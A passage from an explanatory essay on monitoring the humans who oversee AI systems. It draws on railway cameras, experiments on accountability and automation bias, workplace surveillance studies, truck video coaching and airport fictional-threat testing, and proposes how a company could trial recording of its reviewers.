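The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the main train drivers' union, has argued that cameras invade privacy and give the public a false sense of security without solving problems such as fatigue. The union is right that a camera can't stop a train, but positive train control, which brakes automatically if a driver misses a signal or takes a curve too fast, could have prevented the Chatsworth and Philadelphia accidents.

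Cameras have helped crews too. The Amtrak train that derailed near DuPont, Washington, in 2017, killing three people, already had an inward-facing camera. The NTSB reported within days that the footage it had reviewed didn't show the crew using phones. On the audio, the driver commented on the train's excessive speed about six seconds before it derailed. The investigation later examined his training and the railway's preparations for the new route.

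The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s 2023 rule on locomotive recording devices doesn't require sound recording or cover freight trains. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the rule "a step forward" but criticised both omissions in *FRA’s Final Rule on Locomotive Recording Devices Is Inadequate* (2023). Many freight railways have installed cameras anyway, according to the FRA (2023).

It is much less clear whether the cameras reduce accidents. The regulator said they would help railways find areas for improvement, but that was a prediction and not evidence of fewer crashes. Comparing accident rates before and after installation would mislead, because railways were installing positive train control during the same years. Discipline figures would also be ambiguous, since a rise could mean worse conduct or more checking. A better study would compare similar crews whose depots received cameras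 at different times, and count signals passed at danger and speed violations using data sources that predate the cameras.

### Applying these rules to AI oversight

A company that uses AI can copy several of these protections without waiting for a law. It can list the permitted uses of records about its overseers before it collects any, keep an unaltered copy of the records after an incident, and log who opens them. It can also promise not to punish honest mistakes, and let a panel that includes a staff representative decide what counts as reckless.

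A company can't promise that a court, regulator or prosecutor will respect its policy on who may use recordings. No statute like the one for cockpit recordings protects an insurer's record of how long a doctor spent on a claim, and patients' lawyers can ask for that record. Employers should tell staff about this limit at the start, because breaking a promise of confidentiality would be worse than not making one.

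Most offices also lack an independent investigator. After an air crash, the NTSB can examine the airline's training and the aircraft's design, but after a bad AI-assisted decision, the employer usually investigates itself. The managers who chose the software and set the workload may then decide whether the reviewer was careless. Banks are an exception, since their regulators can demand documents and order an expert review, as the PRA did at Citigroup. For serious failures, companies could hire an outside investigator with access to the managers' records as well as the reviewer's.

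The FAA can reward a pilot's honest report by letting them keep their licence. Many people who review AI output have no professional licence, and a contractor's employer can decline to renew the contract without giving a reason. A reporting programme for these reviewers would need to protect them from losing work, and without a union they may have nobody to enforce that protection.

The flight-data programme is a better model for most AI oversight than the accident recorder. A plane crash is obvious, but a wrongly rejected claim or job application may never come to light, so a record that investigators open only after a known failure would often go unused. A company could instead examine a regular sample of decisions with the reviewers' names removed, and have a gatekeeper the reviewers trust ask them about the puzzling ones. In a team of three, removing names wouldn't conceal who made each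 decision, so small offices would need to pool their data or give the analysis to an outsider.

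## Experiments on whether being watched improves oversight

Uber, Citigroup and the American railways kept records of their overseers, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the records made those people more careful. Psychologists have run such comparisons on a small scale, typically by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions afterwards, a condition called accountability, and comparing their mistakes with those of participants who don't expect to.

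### The simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. It used a simplified cockpit on a computer screen. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA on related experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol of their aircraft. They also pressed one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A computer aid announced these events and which button to press. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

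In one experiment in the report, 80 students each handled 100 events. Half of the students had the aid, which failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
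| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the total score by five, but an employer who looked only at the total would not see that the students who had the aid missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce and followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They didn't trust it blindly, since on average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

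In the accountability experiment, the researchers told some students that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their joystick tracking. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors, but those accountable for response times or tracking did not. Employers who give reviewers a monthly scorecard of cleared cases, as Cigna did, may therefore not reduce these errors.

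The result may not apply to experienced professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a similar test in a simulator, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Professionals may also already feel accountable, in which case an experiment that makes them accountable would change little.

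The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. An honest overseer could make the same mistake in an interview after an accident, which is another reason to keep a copy of what was on the screen.

Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, tested how accountability affects professional regulators by giving them a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can help regulators recall the information accurately and avoid giving too much weight to whatever they read last. It also affected how long they took. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments, in which the most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. Dwell time is therefore some evidence of care, at least while reviewers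 don't know that anyone is measuring it.

However, accountability doesn't give reviewers more attention to divide among their tasks. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. An overloaded reviewer who starts checking the AI more carefully will have to neglect something else.

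Adding a second person does not necessarily help either. In another of the group's experiments, two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. Amazon's peer-review rule and the EU's two-person check on biometric matches are both based on the assumption that a second reviewer adds protection. The EU rule is more likely to work because it requires the two people to confirm the match separately.

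### Judging the process or the outcome

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. Before they form an opinion, people should know that they will have to explain it, because afterwards they tend to defend what they have already decided. They shouldn't know what the questioner thinks, or they may just agree. The questioner should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decision than about a particular result.

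Researchers distinguish process accountability, which judges how someone made a decision, from outcome accountability, which judges how it turned out. A doctor reviewing insurance claims, for example, would have to show under process accountability that they had read the file and considered the patient's circumstances. Under outcome accountability, an auditor would count the doctor's wrong decisions.

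Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. Process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities more accurately and abandon failing projects sooner. One explanation is that outcome accountability adds stress without telling people how to improve. But outcome accountability produced better results on tasks that required people to weigh many features together. Reviewing a difficult medical claim may fit that description better than checking two codes does.

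Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know what the evaluator would consider a good process, so they had to think of one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, because their employer has given them a checklist, which they can follow without thinking.

Part of the benefit may also come from how the experiments treated the two groups. Participants who had to explain their process usually got an interview, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Those judged on outcomes sometimes got only a cash bonus for good results. An employer that introduces process checks because it thinks its staff are lazy shouldn't expect the same improvement.

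Both forms of accountability encourage gaming. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which cost the company money. Process accountability can become a ritual in which staff put their effort into looking rigorous.

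Tetlock and Mellers also ask whether greater accountability would make intelligence analysts more accurate or merely change which mistakes they make. Signal detection theory helps to answer this by separating sensitivity from criterion. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI decisions, ten of them bad, and starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5. Accountability could make the reviewer better at telling good decisions from bad (higher sensitivity) or more willing to reject decisions (a shift in criterion).

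| | Before | Readier to reject | Better at telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Bad decisions caught, of 10 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Good decisions rejected, of 990 | 66 | 224 | 66 |

A study that counted only the bad decisions caught would report the same success in both cases, even though the reviewer who had merely become more willing to reject would turn down 158 more good decisions. That may be worthwhile if a miss could kill someone and a false alarm takes only a minute to deal with. It would be a poor result in hiring or benefits, where each false alarm could harm an applicant.

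### Accountability and AI advice

More recent experiments have tested accountability with decision aids and AI advice. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) asked 52 students to identify targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. This suggests that accountability helps most when the automation is poor, but the sample was small, and even the better aid was wrong far more often than most systems that companies use.

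Telling people that they are responsible seems to do much less. Kupfer and Prassl (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to select job applicants with help from AI recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and others received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants. A notice saying "you are responsible for this decision" therefore probably protects the employer more than the applicant.

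People can also give good reasons for bad decisions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone while software offered them between one and six possible actions. After each decision they answered three questions about their reasoning. They understood the criteria and gave sensible reasons, such as a broken camera, but struggled to choose actions that kept the drone from crashing. They rejected everything the software offered in only 50 of 2,800 decisions. Everyone had to answer the questions, so the experiment can't show whether explaining helped. It suggests that employers should compare a reviewer's explanations with the results of the reviewer's decisions.

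None of these experiments isolates the effect of a recording. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) came closer. Forty people played a resource-management game with an automated partner and no experimenter watching. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the researchers told the other half that no data was being collected. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the accountable group shared more resources with their partner, but that the two groups' combined scores with their partners did not differ significantly.

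Wilkins also changed two things at once, because the accountable participants expected both an interview and a record of their play. Many workplaces keep records that probably nobody will ever discuss with the employee, and the experiment doesn't show the effect of such a record alone. Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Someone who behaves carefully for an hour before an interview may pay no attention to a log that has run in the background for three years.

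In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and measured how far the experts corrected it. The researchers knew that every score was wrong, as in a seeded test. The experiment tested the effect of the label, but others could use the same materials to test the effect of being watched, by comparing experts whose corrections will be reviewed with experts whose corrections are anonymous.

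### Monitoring employees

Research on workplace monitoring covers longer periods and ordinary jobs. In the largest review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but they found that it increased stress, whatever form it took.

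Workers had better attitudes when their employer was open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* by Ravid, White and colleagues, also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. It therefore makes sense to tell overseers exactly what the record is for, although the evidence that this improves their attitudes is better than the evidence that it improves their work.

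Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with those of Ravid and colleagues. They found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance and 0.11 between monitoring and stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship with stress is weak, since monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people.

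Monitoring can help in some cases even if its average effect is near zero. *The Invisible Eye?* reports a field study in which employees whose employer assessed them more often provided better service on calls. Frequent assessment gives people more chances to learn what they are doing wrong, so the improvement may have come more from feedback than from surveillance. A call centre can also judge quality by listening to the call, whereas an error missed by someone overseeing an AI system may not be discovered for months.

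Monitoring can also encourage the misconduct it is meant to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to admit to breaking rules, for example by taking unapproved breaks or working slowly on purpose. Employers might choose to monitor staff who already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 people. They told half the participants that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat, and the monitored half cheated more.

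Thiel and colleagues argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their own behaviour because controlling it seems to have become someone else's job. The bankers who moved their conversations to private phones were trying to escape the record, but these participants cheated even though they thought they were being monitored. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were treated fairly. If reviewers react the same way, those at a company that logs every click might leave the real checking to whoever reads the log.

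Most of this research concerns people doing their own work, such as typing or answering calls. Monitoring might help more in oversight, where people usually fail because they stop paying attention, or it might help less, because a good overseer often has nothing visible to do.

### Cameras in trucks

Studies of truck drivers give the best evidence on whether video changes behaviour over months of real work. For *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (2011), Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski studied two American trucking companies for 17 weeks. Each truck's recorder had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver, and it saved a short clip when it sensed a sudden movement such as hard braking.

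For the first four weeks, the devices recorded but gave the drivers no feedback, and managers couldn't see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, a light on the device told drivers when it had saved a clip, and managers reviewed the clips and coached drivers who needed it. Compared with the first four weeks, safety-related events per 10,000 miles fell by about 38% at one company and 52% at the other.

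The cameras ran throughout, so recording alone doesn't explain the fall. The feedback light and the coaching are more likely causes, but the study had no separate control group, so a change in weather or routes could also have contributed. The first four weeks resemble Uber's arrangement before the Tempe crash, in which a camera filmed the operators but managers rarely watched the footage.

Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017) tested warning lights with and without coaching from a supervisor in *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System (IVMS) to Reduce Risky Driving Behaviors in Commercial Drivers*. They put recorders in 315 vehicles and followed them for about two years. A control group received no feedback. Other drivers had only the warning lights in one period, and in another they had the lights and watched clips of their risky driving with a supervisor.

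| Comparison | Odds ratio for risky driving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lights only, against no feedback | 0.86 | 0.51 to 1.43 |
| Lights and coaching, against no feedback | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.82 |
| Lights and coaching, against lights only | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.86 |

An odds ratio below 1 means risky driving fell more with the first arrangement in each row than with the second. Coaching with the lights roughly halved the odds compared with recording alone, but the lights by themselves had no clear effect. Risky driving also declined in the control group. The recorders might have made drivers more careful, but every vehicle in the study had one, so there is no way to check.

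These results support the system Uber introduced after the crash, which sent clips to a supervisor, more than they support its old cameras. They also suggest that footage stored only for investigators won't do much to prevent accidents. However, the researchers measured risky driving, such as hard braking, rather than crashes, which are much rarer and may not fall in proportion. The drivers were also controlling the vehicle themselves, so their mistakes often caused a jolt that triggered the recorder. Failing to supervise a self-driving car, or approving a bad AI decision without reading it, causes no jolt, so a coach would have nothing to review.

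### Fictional threats at the airport

Airports solve that problem by giving screeners fake threats to catch. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, a message shows that the threat was fake. If the screener clears the bag, a message shows what they missed. Over time, the results can be used to calculate each screener's detection rate, though a fair assessment also needs their false alarms.

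Real workplaces have used the practice for years, unlike Anthropic's single test of people approving a coding agent's commands. But a screener sees only a few fictional threats per shift, and some are much harder to spot than others, so managers need months of results before they can compare screeners.

The fictional threats may also help screeners by making threats less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered artificial images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues, found that people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Most remedies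 the researchers tried didn't work, but short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback reduced the misses.

A company that plants too many bad items in its reviewers' queue will therefore overestimate how well they perform when errors are rare. The extra bad items may also make reviewers better at catching real errors, but they lead to more false alarms because reviewers become more willing to reject.

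It is harder to tell how much the feedback itself improves detection, because screeners also receive training. In *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*, Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter (2007) found that screeners detected more fictional threats at work after practising with software that adjusted to their weaknesses. This is good evidence for training and shows that seeded tests can measure whether it works, but it doesn't show that being tested would have helped without the practice.

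Screeners can adapt in ways that raise their scores but not security. They may recognise particular pictures if the image library is small, or notice odd edges where the software has pasted a weapon into a bag. A company that plants errors in AI decisions faces the same problem if the errors all look alike, so it should keep adding new ones, preferably based on mistakes the system has made.

Good scores on planted images also don't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. These tests also covered body scans and hand searches, so they don't prove that the X-ray scores were wrong. But they show why an organisation should sometimes test its entire process, including what happens after a reviewer raises an alarm.

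### The missing comparison

No study described here compares people doing the same oversight job with and without a record and follows both groups long enough to count serious failures. The laboratory experiments lasted hours at most and usually combined recording with an interview. The truck studies lasted longer, but every vehicle had a recorder.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an ongoing trial that researchers at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore are due to finish in December 2027, examines how people use AI forecasts. It separates liability for errors from contestability and from auditability, meaning whether anyone monitors the person's performance. The trial should help show whether monitoring matters apart from the threat of blame, but it measures reliance on advice, not accidents.

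A company with many reviewers could run the missing comparison itself by randomly assigning teams to work without an individual record, with a record that managers open only after a failure, or with the same record plus regular coaching. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of recording, and comparing the last two would show what coaching adds.

The company would need a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the record. Otherwise the recorded teams might seem to make more mistakes because their mistakes were easier to discover. Independent experts could check a random sample of decisions from every team without knowing which teams had a record. They should count good decisions that reviewers rejected as well as bad ones they let through.

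The rarer serious failures are, the larger such a trial must be. If recording halves the failure rate, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 47 failures in the unrecorded group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one decision in 10,000 fails, that means about 470,000 decisions per group. The company would need more decisions if some reviewers were much more careful than others.

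An insurer could reach that number quickly, since Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims in two months. But a carmaker would need dozens of fatal crashes in the unrecorded group, which could take billions of miles, so it would have to rely on near misses and glances away from the road. Those measures are useful only if they predict crashes, which the company would have to test separately.
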